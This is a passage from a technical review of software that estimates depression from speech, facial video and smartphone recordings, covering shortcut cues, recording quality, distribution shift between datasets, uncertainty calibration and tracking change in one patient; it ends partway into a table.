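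Watawana and colleagues recommend using only the participants' turns, or designing evaluations that would expose the bias. Tang and colleagues take the first approach by using speaker diarization on E-DAIC. This removes most of the problem, but some remains because people repeat questions in their answers. In the published excerpts, participants say "therapy is useful" and "how do I cope with my emotions". The number and length of the turns could also reveal that an interviewer asked follow-up questions.

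A system that uses only voice and face does not process these words, but they may still affect it. If the recording includes the interviewer's voice, an audio model could learn to recognise part of the script. Talking about past therapy may also change how people sound and look, whatever their current symptoms. Researchers could test for this by comparing estimates from passages in which everyone answered the same question.

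### Smartphone photographs

Everyday recordings have no interviewer whose questions could reveal the label. For the MoodCapture study, Nepal and colleagues recruited 177 people across the United States through online advertisements and confirmed that all had major depression. For 90 days, an app prompted participants three times a day to report their symptoms. The phone took up to five photographs while they responded to "I have felt down, depressed, or hopeless". Participants had agreed to be photographed but did not know exactly when it happened.

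The questionnaire was a modified PHQ-8 that asked mostly about the past four hours instead of the past two weeks. Each answer was a number from 0 to 100, for a maximum of 800. The researchers counted totals above 334 as indicating depression, which corresponds to the usual cut-off of 10 out of 24.

The participants were divided into five groups, and testing used only people whose photographs were not used in training. Each person contributed 623 photographs on average, so dividing the photographs at random would have let a model recognise people by their faces or their bedroom walls.

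The best model overall used the three-dimensional positions of points on the face, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and an MAE of 130.3 points. A baseline that used only the person's age, gender and time spent on the questionnaire had an MAE of 138.2. These errors convert to 3.9 and 4.1 points on the usual 24-point scale, so the photographs reduced the average error by about a quarter of a point. EviDep's error of 3.7 on DAIC-WOZ is a larger improvement over a simple baseline, because guessing the mean there gives an error of about 5.5.

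The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.61 for a neural network, but a correlation of only 0.03 between the network's predictions and the true classes. These figures are incompatible, because with the class proportions in this dataset, a balanced accuracy of 0.61 implies a correlation of about 0.2 or more.

Some of the small improvement may not come from facial expressions, because the positions of facial points also depend on the distance and angle at which a person holds the phone. Points on the right side of the face were among the most influential, which Nepal and colleagues link to the way right-handed people hold their phones. People also hold a phone differently when lying in bed than when sitting at a desk, and this difference could be a useful sign of depression in one person but reflect night shifts in another.

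Dartmouth's *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024) announced 75 per cent accuracy and described the app, MoodCapture, as able to "reliably detect the onset of depression". The study could not test onset, because every participant already had depression. Because 67 per cent of the photographs were in the depressed class, always answering "depressed" would have been right two-thirds of the time. *FacePsy* (2024), which describes a later system for studying faces during phone use, notes that the MoodCapture team had not released its app, data or models, so other researchers have had little opportunity to check the results.

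### WhatsApp voice messages

Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, studied voice messages that 160 Brazilians recorded on their own phones. They trained seven types of classifier on one message from each of 45 patients with depression and 41 healthy volunteers. They then tested the classifiers on 33 patients and 41 healthy volunteers from a separate institution.

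The patients in the training set had sent their messages to their doctor or the doctor's secretary while they had symptoms, whereas the healthy volunteers chose messages from their everyday conversations. A classifier could therefore learn how people talk to a doctor's office, or what kind of message people are willing to share with researchers, instead of how depression sounds.

The test set provides some protection against this shortcut, because both groups in it counted from 1 to 10 and described their past week. A model that had only learned to recognise messages to a doctor should have done badly on it.

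| Test recordings | Number | Always answering "healthy" | Range of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, past week | 36 | 58% | 83–92% |
| Men, past week | 36 | 56% | 61–75% |
| Women, counting | 37 | 57% | 70–84% |
| Men, counting | 35 | 57% | 63–80% |

The result for women describing their week is impressive, since even the weakest model was well above the baseline. But the best accuracy, 92 per cent, is only 33 correct answers out of 36, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. It is also the highest of seven models' scores on the test data, and choosing a model by its test score exaggerates its accuracy. The paper's plots mark the cut-off that best separates the two groups in the test set for each model. If the reported accuracies use those cut-offs, fitting them to the test data has inflated the accuracies further.

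The results for men are much less certain. The training set included only eight depressed men. For the past-week task, the best area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person) was 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.91.

Otani and colleagues report that healthy people were repeatedly misclassified as depressed when their messages contained loud background noise or overlapping voices. They removed every silence of at least a tenth of a second, using a fixed loudness threshold. This shortened the test recordings by 29 per cent and discarded most of the information about pauses, one of the better-supported signs of depression. Background noise can also push a pause above the threshold, so the procedure removes less from noisy messages than from quiet ones.

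Like MoodCapture, the study used different people for training and testing, so its models could not have relied on recognising individuals. They could still have relied on differences in where and how patients and healthy people recorded themselves. Researchers could check for this by running the same models on the silences that the study removed.

### Quality gates

A quality gate is a rule that rejects a recording before the model scores it. For sound, it could require a minimum amount of speech, no clipping (distortion from a signal too loud for the microphone) and a voice much louder than the background noise. For video, it could require a minimum frame rate and the whole face to be visible in most frames.

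As a general rule, *Artificial Intelligence Procedure for the Screening of Genetic Syndromes* recommends a microphone whose own noise is at least 15 decibels below the person's softest speech. Developers could apply the same margin to background noise. Awan and colleagues played speech at 67 decibels, measured 30 centimetres from the mouth, in clinic rooms with noise levels of 55 to 59 decibels. The margin was only 8 to 12 decibels, so these recordings would not meet the rule. At 2.5 centimetres, the voice would be about 22 decibels louder and would meet it easily. Asking the person to hold the phone closer may therefore work better than cleaning up the recording afterwards.

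Developers should set each limit by measuring how much the error in the depression score grows as recording quality falls, because a recording that sounds acceptable may still distort the features. They should also report who the gate rejects, since people with severe depression may speak too softly to pass, and people with cheap phones or crowded homes may fail repeatedly. In Kintsugi's study, 31 per cent of otherwise eligible people had invalid audio. If a gate rejects that many people, developers need to provide another way to assess them.

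### Silence-only controls

Quality gates that remove poor recordings do not detect shortcuts, because an excellent recording can also contain them. Jouaiti and Ma recommend that researchers routinely test their models on short excerpts and passages without speech. For a severity score, the right baseline is the error from always guessing the mean. If a model trained on silence has a clearly lower error than this baseline, something other than speech is revealing part of the score.

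The test set must be large enough to distinguish the silence-only model's result from chance. Researchers can check this by shuffling the scores among the participants many times, retraining the model each time, and counting how often its error is as low as it was with the unshuffled scores.

Researchers can also test other parts of a recording for cues that do not come from the patient. They can black out the face and train on the background, or train on the interviewer's turns alone. They can also try to predict the clinic or type of phone from the features. Successful prediction does not prove that the depression model uses this information unless patients and controls differ in clinic or phone and the model's accuracy disappears when researchers balance the two groups on these factors.

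### Paired recordings on several devices

To measure how much the device changes an estimate, researchers can record the same speech on several devices at once, as Busquet and colleagues did, and run the depression model on every version. For person i, the difference is:

Dᵢ = estimate from the phoneᵢ − estimate from the reference deviceᵢ

The mean of these differences is the device's bias, and their standard deviation is the random error the device adds. Both are in questionnaire points, so they are easier to interpret than changes in shimmer.

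A high correlation between devices would not show that their scores agree. Suppose that five people have estimated PHQ-8 scores of 4, 7, 8, 12 and 15 on the reference device and 3 points more on a phone. The correlation is perfect, but four people reach the screening cut-off of 10 on the phone, compared with two on the reference device. Developers could correct this constant bias for a known phone, but they would have to account for random differences by widening the prediction intervals.

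Developers cannot test every type of phone, since MoodCapture's 177 participants alone used 87. They can test a varied sample and use the spread between devices to estimate the error on an untested one. Awan and colleagues add that different units of the same model also need checking. Rooms are easier to vary, because software can simulate them. In *Automatic Quality Control and Enhancement for Voice-Based Remote Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2019), researchers trained a classifier on clean recordings and tested it on recordings filtered to imitate rooms with reverberation times (RT60) of 0.3 to 1.8 seconds.

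Simultaneous recordings measure only the device's effect, because the speech is identical. A person's speech also varies from one recording to the next on the same phone, and only repeated recordings can measure that. Cummins et al. (2025) published a protocol for a study of this variation. They also call for researchers to report and justify their recording procedures more consistently. Otherwise, other teams cannot tell whether a different result comes from the patients or the equipment.

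## Distribution shift between the people studied and the people assessed

Software can fail even with perfect recordings if the people it assesses differ from those in its training data. This is a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Few researchers test for it. Only 2 of the 68 voice studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed checked their findings on an independent sample or a different dataset.

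### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a recording and Y the person's depression score. There are two ways to write how often each combination of recording and score occurs in a population:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Different parts of this equation can change between the training data and a clinic:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Remedy | Data needed from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
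| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of recordings | More older speakers, another accent or cheaper phones | Give more weight to study participants who resemble the clinic's patients | Recordings |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), how common each score is | Training on psychiatric patients, use in general practice | Adjust the estimates to local scores | The local distribution of scores |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), what a given recording implies about the score | Slow speech caused by another illness or a medicine | Recalibrate or retrain | Recordings paired with scores |

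*JAWS* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between input and label stays the same. For example, people who sound alike have the same distribution of depression scores in the study and the clinic, but the clinic has a different mix of people. Researchers can therefore reuse the scores they already have.

Prevalence shift requires a correction to the estimate itself. Suppose that software gives someone a 60 per cent probability of depression, and that 30 per cent of the people in its training data were depressed. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In a clinic where 10 per cent are depressed, the corrected odds are:

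1.5 × (0.1/0.9) / (0.3/0.7) = 0.39

That is a probability of 28 per cent. Severity scores need a similar correction. Suppose the best estimate is halfway between the score estimated from voice alone and the population's average score. If the voice-only estimate is a PHQ-8 score of 12, the best estimate is 11 in a population that averages 10, but 8.5 in one that averages 5 and whose scores vary just as much.

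Neither correction helps with concept shift, where the link between recordings and depression scores differs between groups. Multiple sclerosis can slow speech and make the voice harsh, so the same recording may imply a lower depression score in someone with the disease than in someone without it. Culture can change the link too, for instance if people in one country report low mood on questionnaires more readily than equally depressed people in another.

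The kind of shift also depends on which features the model receives. An 80-year-old who speaks slowly is a case of covariate shift if the features reveal the speaker's age. If the model receives only speech rate and pauses, the same person is a case of concept shift, because the same inputs now correspond to different scores.

Developers often cannot tell from recordings alone which kind of shift has occurred. If a clinic has twice as many slow speakers as the training data, it may have more older patients, more depressed ones or more with multiple sclerosis. The right correction depends on the cause, so developers need at least some questionnaire scores from that clinic.

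### AUC and the corpus-only baseline

Researchers often pool several small speech collections, or corpora, to get enough people. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, show how pooling can hide distribution shift. They combined five corpora with 590 speakers:

| Corpus | Language | Task | People | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
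| ANDROIDS | Italian | Reading | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | Interview | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Mandarin | Answers to prompts | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | Interview | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | Reading and self-introduction | 88 | 10 (11%) |

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person in which the model gives the depressed person the higher value, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

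A predictor can beat 0.5 without any information about individuals. Suppose that it knows only which corpus each person comes from, and gives everyone in a corpus the share of depressed people there. Let corpus k have Pₖ depressed people, Nₖ non-depressed people and a share pₖ, and let P and N be the totals. A depressed person from corpus j outranks a non-depressed person from corpus k whenever pⱼ is larger than pₖ, and the two tie when the shares are equal. Counting the pairs gives:

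AUC = [Σ PⱼNₖ (where pⱼ > pₖ) + ½ Σ PⱼNₖ (where pⱼ = pₖ)] / (P × N)

Take two invented corpora of 100 people each. The hospital corpus has 60 depressed people and 40 others, and the community corpus has 10 and 90. That makes 70 × 130 = 9,100 pairs:

| Depressed person from | Non-depressed person from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Community | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | Correct | 5,400 |
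| Hospital | Hospital | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | Tie | 1,200 |
| Community | Community | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| Community | Hospital | 10 × 40 = 400 | Wrong | 0 |

The corpus-only predictor has an AUC of 7,050/9,100, or 0.77, even though it cannot distinguish between any two people in the same corpus. A researcher might call the same AUC promising for a voice model. If both corpora had the same share of depressed people, every pair would tie and the corpus-only AUC would be 0.5.

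For the five real corpora, the credit is 45,996 out of 66,000 pairs, an AUC of 0.697. More than half of the correctly ranked pairs include a depressed person from ANDROIDS, so a model could rank those pairs correctly just by recognising Italian. Only 19 per cent of all pairs compare two people from the same corpus, so a pooled AUC depends mostly on comparisons between people from different corpora.

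A system can also reduce its error in estimating severity by recognising which corpus a recording came from. If two equally large corpora have mean PHQ-8 scores of 4 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 5, guessing the overall mean of 8 for everyone would give an RMSE of 6.4. Guessing the mean of each person's corpus would reduce it to 5.0.

### Results of the five-corpus audit

Polak and colleagues represented each voice in six ways, using the eGeMAPS measurements and embeddings from five pretrained speech networks. They first trained a simple classifier to identify which corpus each person came from. It was right for 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of people, whereas always naming the largest corpus would have been right for 27.5 per cent. They had already equalised the average loudness of the recordings and removed the interviewer's speech from DAIC-WOZ, so neither average loudness nor the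 interviewer's voice explains the result.

They then trained classifiers to predict depression and tested them in two ways. In pooled testing, the people in the test set were not in the training set but came from the same five corpora. In the other test, they held out one whole corpus at a time.

| Features | AUC, pooled | AUC, corpus held out |
|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| HuBERT | 0.67 | 0.46 |
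| WavLM-Base | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| XLS-R | 0.73 | 0.43 |

None of the models did better than guessing on a new corpus. Even in pooled testing, five of the six had an AUC below 0.697, the value achievable by knowing only which corpus a recording came from. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's AUC to find its "real" accuracy, because a model may use only part of the information about the corpus.

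To check whether the models could exploit differences in prevalence, the researchers randomly shuffled the depression labels within each corpus. Shuffling destroys any link between voice and depression but keeps each corpus's share of depressed people. If pooled testing still gives a higher AUC than held-out testing, the advantage must come from the corpus. They did this for three combinations of corpora:

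| Corpora | People | Corpus-only AUC | Remaining advantage of pooled testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| Adding DAIC-WOZ | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| Adding ANDROIDS | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The advantage was larger when the corpus-only AUC was higher, as the explanation predicts, but three overlapping combinations are too few to establish a numerical relationship. The advantage of 0.060 is also much smaller than the gaps of 0.21 to 0.29 that the pretrained networks had with the real labels.

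A second control suggests a larger effect. The researchers removed people until about 19 per cent of each corpus was depressed, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. The gap between pooled and held-out testing fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for WavLM-Base, and from 0.113 in this separate analysis to −0.032 for eGeMAPS. Removing a similar number of people without changing the prevalences made almost no difference.

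That comparison is imperfectly matched because equalising leaves about 86 depressed people out of 454, while the size-matched sample has about 116 out of 455. Training on fewer depressed people could explain part of the fall. The 95 per cent interval for the WavLM-Base gap after equalisation runs from −0.067 to 0.115, so a sizeable gap may remain. Together the controls make it likely that prevalence contributes to the pooled results, but they give different estimates of how much.

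The audit cannot separate the effects of the other differences between the corpora, because language, task, recording conditions, recruitment and the definition of depression all change together, and English and Italian have one corpus each. The two MPDD corpora together include only 21 depressed people. Polak and colleagues trained only simple classifiers on fixed features, and acknowledge that systems with fully retrained networks may behave differently.

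### Transfer between clinics and languages

Accuracy can fall sharply even when the language and task stay the same. Menne and colleagues asked people at clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg to tell a positive and a negative story about their lives. Their earlier model had an AUC of 0.93 in the Aachen group. A speech model trained in Aachen and tested in Oldenburg had an AUC of 0.63, while a model that used only age, sex and years of education had an AUC of 0.67. The speech model identified 19 of the 20 patients in Oldenburg but also flagged 13 of the 19 healthy people.

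The two groups differed in several ways at once. The Aachen group used an iPad, and the Oldenburg group used a Samsung tablet. The Aachen patients were younger than the Oldenburg patients (26 years on average, against 38), more depressed (a BDI-II score of 26, against 16) and more often on antidepressants (68 per cent, against 27).

During the negative story, higher values on one measure of shimmer went with higher depression scores in Aachen (a correlation of 0.29) but lower ones in Oldenburg (−0.47). Menne and colleagues attribute the reversal to recording conditions. But patients had almost the same average shimmer at both clinics, 14.7, while healthy people averaged 12.7 in Aachen and 16.9 in Oldenburg. A tablet that simply raised everyone's shimmer would have raised the patients' too. Recording conditions may still have affected the groups differently, but the healthy volunteers may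 also have differed between the clinics.

Models can also fail when the language changes. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, which can mask the flat intonation that an English-trained model associates with depression. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on English interviews from E-DAIC and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers from MODMA, five of them depressed. Both linear models labelled all ten "not depressed". After Mandarin speakers were added to the training data, the same two models found three of the five depressed people with no false alarms. The test set is so small that this result only hints that training on local speakers helps.

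Those linear models used embeddings from WavLM-Base+. A larger version of the network was more accurate in English but less accurate in Mandarin, possibly because it had specialised more in English speech. Higher accuracy on an English benchmark therefore does not reliably predict higher accuracy in another language.

*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that predict severity scores were trained and tested across German, Hungarian and Italian. RMSEs were generally between 8.3 and 9.8 points, but a model trained on German and Hungarian reached 5.1 on Italian. The lower error could mean that the model transferred well, or only that scores in the Italian sample varied little.

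### English speakers to patients with multiple sclerosis

Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*. They trained models on 135 participants from DAIC-WOZ and applied them to 50 Swiss German speakers with multiple sclerosis, who described the weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass". Their main result was a balanced accuracy (also called average recall) of 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

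However, the figure covers 94 people, because the researchers added 44 other DAIC-WOZ participants to the test set. The model identified 7 of the 17 depressed people (41 per cent) and correctly classified 70 of the other 77 as not depressed (91 per cent). Only 4 of the 17 depressed people had multiple sclerosis, so the model could have missed all four and still produced the same result.

The best model in the study probably missed all four depressed people with multiple sclerosis. It used an emotion-recognition network's estimate of how positive the voice sounded, and its average recall was 74 per cent. It identified 13 of the 17 depressed people in the combined test set. In a separate test on the DAIC-WOZ participants alone, the same type of model with the same feature identified all 13 depressed people. If both results come from one trained model, as the study's design implies, the four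 people it missed in the combined set were the four with multiple sclerosis.

The study therefore provides almost no evidence that software can detect depression in people with multiple sclerosis. It was also an easy test of concept shift, because the patients had little disability and probably few speech problems. Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of disease, language and recording conditions.

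### Why the results differ

The studies use similar words for different tests of generalization. Tao and colleagues report "strong cross-linguistic generalizability" for a method first developed on Italian speech. They retrained it on MODMA, a Mandarin dataset, and tested it on other people from the same dataset, so they reused the method's design but not a trained model. They distinguish this from transfer learning, in which a model carries over what it learned from another dataset. Their result suggests that Mandarin speech contains usable signs of depression, at least within this dataset.

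Le, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression*, report an AUC of 0.934 for 251 Vietnamese and Japanese speakers. They pooled both groups for training and testing, and never trained on one country and tested on the other. By their main cut-offs, 45.9 per cent of the Vietnamese and 19.5 per cent of the Japanese were at risk, so knowing only a speaker's country would give an AUC of about 0.65. This difference in prevalence cannot explain the whole result, because the AUC was also above 0.9 within each country.

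The labels in that study are a bigger concern, because the direction of the prevalence shift depends on which label is used. Of the 128 Japanese participants, 93 had a clinical diagnosis of major depression, compared with 23 of the 123 Vietnamese. By cut-off score, however, depression was far less common among the Japanese. The scores also came from different scales, as clinicians rated the Japanese participants on the Hamilton scale, while the Vietnamese rated themselves on a Beck questionnaire.

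| Study | Who was in the test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | New people from the same two corpora | AUC 0.93 |
| Tao and colleagues | New people from the same corpus | F1 0.82–0.85 |
| Polak and colleagues | New people from the same five corpora | AUC 0.63–0.73 |
| Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues | 44 people from the training corpus and 50 from a new one | Average recall 66% |
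| Menne and colleagues | People from a new clinic | AUC 0.63 |
| Polak and colleagues | People from a new corpus | AUC 0.43–0.48 |
| Pattanayak and colleagues | People from a new corpus, speaking another language | 0 of 5 depressed people found by linear models |

The measures are not interchangeable, but the best results come from tests on familiar corpora. Some published results come from an even easier test, in which parts of one person's recording appear in both the training and the test data. Pattanayak and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the same Mandarin recordings with and without this overlap. The F1 was 0.628 when they kept each speaker in only one of the two sets, and rose to 0.856 when they split three-second segments at random, because the model could then recognise the speakers.

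### Stated uncertainty under shift

A trustworthy system should give wider intervals when its accuracy falls in a new population. Conformal prediction does not widen them automatically, because its coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration data and the new cases are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two groups, where the group with small errors is over-represented in the calibration data. The resulting intervals are too narrow for the new population, so coverage fails.

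Suppose that developers calibrate a PHQ-8 system on 200 people and then use it in a clinic for older adults:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 180 people | 20 people |
| Errors of 7 points or less | 172 (96%) | 9 (45%) |
| Share of the clinic's patients | 20% | 80% |

A 90 per cent interval uses the 181st smallest of the 200 errors. Since 172 + 9 = 181, the margin is 7 points. At the clinic, the coverage is 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 45, or about 55 per cent. The software would still label its intervals as 90 per cent, and its output would not show the lower coverage.

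A model's epistemic uncertainty should rise for people unlike those it was trained on, and sometimes it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on one group of patients and applied to 300 from another. Its epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high in the new group, depending on the measure, while its aleatoric uncertainty hardly changed.

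That rise may be too small to matter. In the earlier evidential regression example, the aleatoric variance was 8 and the epistemic variance was 2. Multiplying the epistemic variance by 1.47 raises the total from 10 to 10.9, which widens the interval by less than 5 per cent. The older adults in the hypothetical clinic need a much larger correction.

In other fields, models' stated confidence has been an unreliable guide to their errors under distribution shift. The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its main title with the retinal benchmark mentioned earlier, tested whether models could avoid errors by withholding their least confident 10 per cent of predictions. The benefit disappeared as the shift grew, and withholding made the most overconfident models less accurate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests that included cancer detection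 at a new hospital system. As the shift grew, abstention no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) proposes a method that takes the new inputs into account and raises the uncertainty for those far from the training data. For depression software, this could help with an unfamiliar accent or microphone. It could not help with concept shift when the inputs look familiar, such as when a patient with multiple sclerosis produces the same features as a depressed person in the training data.

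### Reweighting

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift by weighting the calibration errors. Each person's weight is how common such people are in the clinic divided by how common they are in the calibration set. In the invented clinic, people under 65 get a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and older people get 0.8/0.1, or 8.

For a new patient over 65, the weights add up to 180 × 0.22 + 20 × 8 + 8, or about 208. The last 8 is the new patient's own weight, and their unknown error is treated as larger than all the others. The margin must cover errors that carry 90 per cent of the total weight, or about 187. All 180 younger people and 18 of the older ones contribute only about 184, so the margin must also cover the 19th smallest error among the older people. If that error is 12 points, the margin rises from 7 to 12.

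The wider margin depends heavily on a few people. Measured by effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 200 calibration cases provide only about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

Weighting by age requires only the clinic's age distribution, but it assumes that older people at the clinic resemble older people in the study. Developers can account for everything audible by training a classifier to distinguish study recordings from clinic recordings and calculating the weights from its output. This works only if the two sets of recordings overlap. Classifiers in the five-corpus audit identified each recording's corpus almost perfectly, so few recordings in one corpus resembled those in another. With so little overlap, the method would give nearly every calibration case a weight close to zero.

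Estimating the weights also adds error, which *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) includes in its calculations. Weighting the training data is a different technique, with mixed results. When Polak and colleagues used it to balance the prevalences, the gap between pooled and held-out testing fell from 0.113 to 0.052 for eGeMAPS, but only from 0.206 to 0.194 for WavLM-Base.

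### Local recalibration

Recalibration uses new recordings and questionnaire scores from the place where the software will run. It can correct the intervals for any of the three shifts, as long as later patients resemble the people in the new sample. Participants should be randomly selected from those the software will assess. If a clinic recruits only patients whom doctors already suspect of having depression, the sample will have the wrong prevalence.

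A small sample is enough to correct a constant bias. If errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average error among 50 people has a standard error of 4/√50, or about 0.6 points. Developers could detect that the software overestimates by 3 points and subtract 3 from each estimate. They need more people to set reliable interval margins, and still more to set separate margins for older patients or those with another illness.

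Recalibration cannot restore information that the model has lost. If its AUC is near 0.5 in a new population, as in the held-out corpora, correctly calibrated intervals will be about as wide as if the software had ignored the recording. Developers then have to retrain the model, which requires far more local data than recalibration. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests an intermediate step, in which developers keep the old model and use a small local sample to train a second one that predicts when the old one will be wrong. This avoids fitting a large new model to too few labels, but the method is for classification and would need adapting to severity scores.

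### Monitoring for drift

A recalibrated system can become inaccurate again when a clinic changes its tablets or starts seeing different patients. Clinics can watch for some changes without questionnaires by tracking patients' ages, device types, the average estimate and the share of withheld results. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate. Concept shift may leave them all unchanged, so clinics also need questionnaire scores from some patients.

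Suppose a clinic gives the PHQ-8 to 100 randomly chosen patients and checks how many scores fall outside the 90 per cent intervals. It expects 10, and raises an alarm at 16 or more. The chance of a false alarm is about 4 per cent if coverage is still 90 per cent, and the chance of detecting a fall to 80 per cent is about 87 per cent. If the clinic repeated the check every month, it would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm an alarm with a second sample before changing the system.

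The intervals can also adjust themselves. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) cites a method by Gibbs and Candès that changes the target after each result. If α is the intended share of misses and αₜ the value in use for patient t, the rule is:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the score fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore offset the change from one miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 10 per cent even if the population changes.

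Like the basic conformal method, the rule controls only average coverage. It also needs a questionnaire score for every patient it learns from. If clinics give the questionnaire only to people with high estimates, neither the rule nor the monthly check can detect severely depressed patients whose estimates are too low.

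## Measuring change in one person over time

Recalibration can make a system's estimates right on average for a clinic's patients, but a clinic that monitors treatment needs to know whether one patient has improved since the last visit. Software can rank people well by severity and still fail to detect this. Suppose that a system estimates the PHQ-8 scores of five people in May and again in June:

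| Person | Recorded, May | Estimate, May | Recorded, June | Estimate, June | Recorded change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | +5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 14 | 11 | +5 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 15 | 13 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| E | 17 | 19 | 22 | 19 | +5 | 0 |

The estimates correlate with the recorded scores at 0.91 in May and 0.93 in June. Their average error is 2.5 points, well below EviDep's 3.7 on DAIC-WOZ, yet the system misses every change. This could happen if it had learned stable traits, such as age, sex or a naturally hoarse voice, that were associated with higher scores in its training data. The problem cannot be detected in a test that records each person only once.

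### The smallest detectable change

Test-retest reliability is how well repeated measurements agree when a person's condition has not changed. Researchers usually report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between people. Responsiveness is how far the measurement moves when the person's condition does change. The smallest detectable change (SDC) is the smallest difference between two measurements that repeat error alone would rarely produce:

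SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

Here the SEM is the standard deviation of the system's estimates over many recordings of a person whose depression severity has not changed. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimates from two recordings of that person have a 5 per cent chance of differing by more than the SDC.

A plausible repeat error of 2 points on the PHQ-8 gives a smallest detectable change (SDC) of 1.96 × 1.414 × 2, or 5.5 points. This is slightly more than the five points that clinicians regard as important. A repeat error of 3 points gives an SDC of 8.3 points. To detect a five-point change in one patient, a system would need a repeat error of 1.8 points or less. The questionnaire doesn't meet that standard either, since its repeat error (SEM) of about 2.7 points gives an SDC of 7.5.

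A small smallest detectable change (SDC) is useful only if the system's estimates also respond to real change. The system in the table has an SDC of zero because its estimates never change. If another system had an SDC of 5.5 points but registered only half of any real change, a person's severity would have to change by 11 points before the system could detect it. Systems that pull their estimates towards the middle of the scale may well shrink changes in this way.

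### The uncertainty of a difference

With EviDep's RMSE of 4.4, a 90 per cent interval extends 7.2 points on either side of each estimate. Adding the margins from two visits gives 14.5 points for the change between them, which is too wide. Independent errors rarely reach opposite extremes together, and part of the error is usually the same at both visits, so it cancels when the clinic subtracts one estimate from the other. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors and ρ is the correlation between them:

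SD of the difference = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the error of 4.4 points combines a personal offset, which stays the same at every visit and has a standard deviation of 3.9 points across people, with a repeat error of 2 points. The correlation between errors at two visits, ρ, is then about 0.79.

| Method | 90% margin for the change |
|---|---|
| Add the two margins | 14.5 points |
| Treat the errors as independent (ρ = 0) | 10.2 points |
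| Account for the constant offset (ρ = 0.79) | 4.7 points |

A system can therefore be too inaccurate to place a patient in a severity band but still precise enough to follow that patient over time, provided it responds to change. Clinicians cannot tell whether a system is precise enough for this from two separate intervals, because the intervals do not include ρ. Developers have to estimate ρ from repeated recordings of the same people.

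A constant error cancels out when a patient's estimates are compared over time, but a new phone can change the error. Suppose a patient's score stays at 14, but the old phone makes the estimate 3 points too high and the new one makes it 2 points too low. The estimate falls from 17 to 12, which looks like a clinically important recovery. Later recordings on the new phone will have the same error, so collecting more of them won't expose the mistake. Svoboda, Marciniak and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone‑versus‑Headset Speech‑Feature Pipelines*, warn that phones' built-in noise reduction differs between devices, so a software update might cause a similar jump. A clinic can ask the patient to record on both phones on the same day and measure the difference. If the old phone is gone, the clinic has to start a new series of estimates.

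### Repeatability of speech features

Cummins, White and colleagues (2025), in *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, review studies that recorded the same people more than once:

| Study | People | Schedule | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
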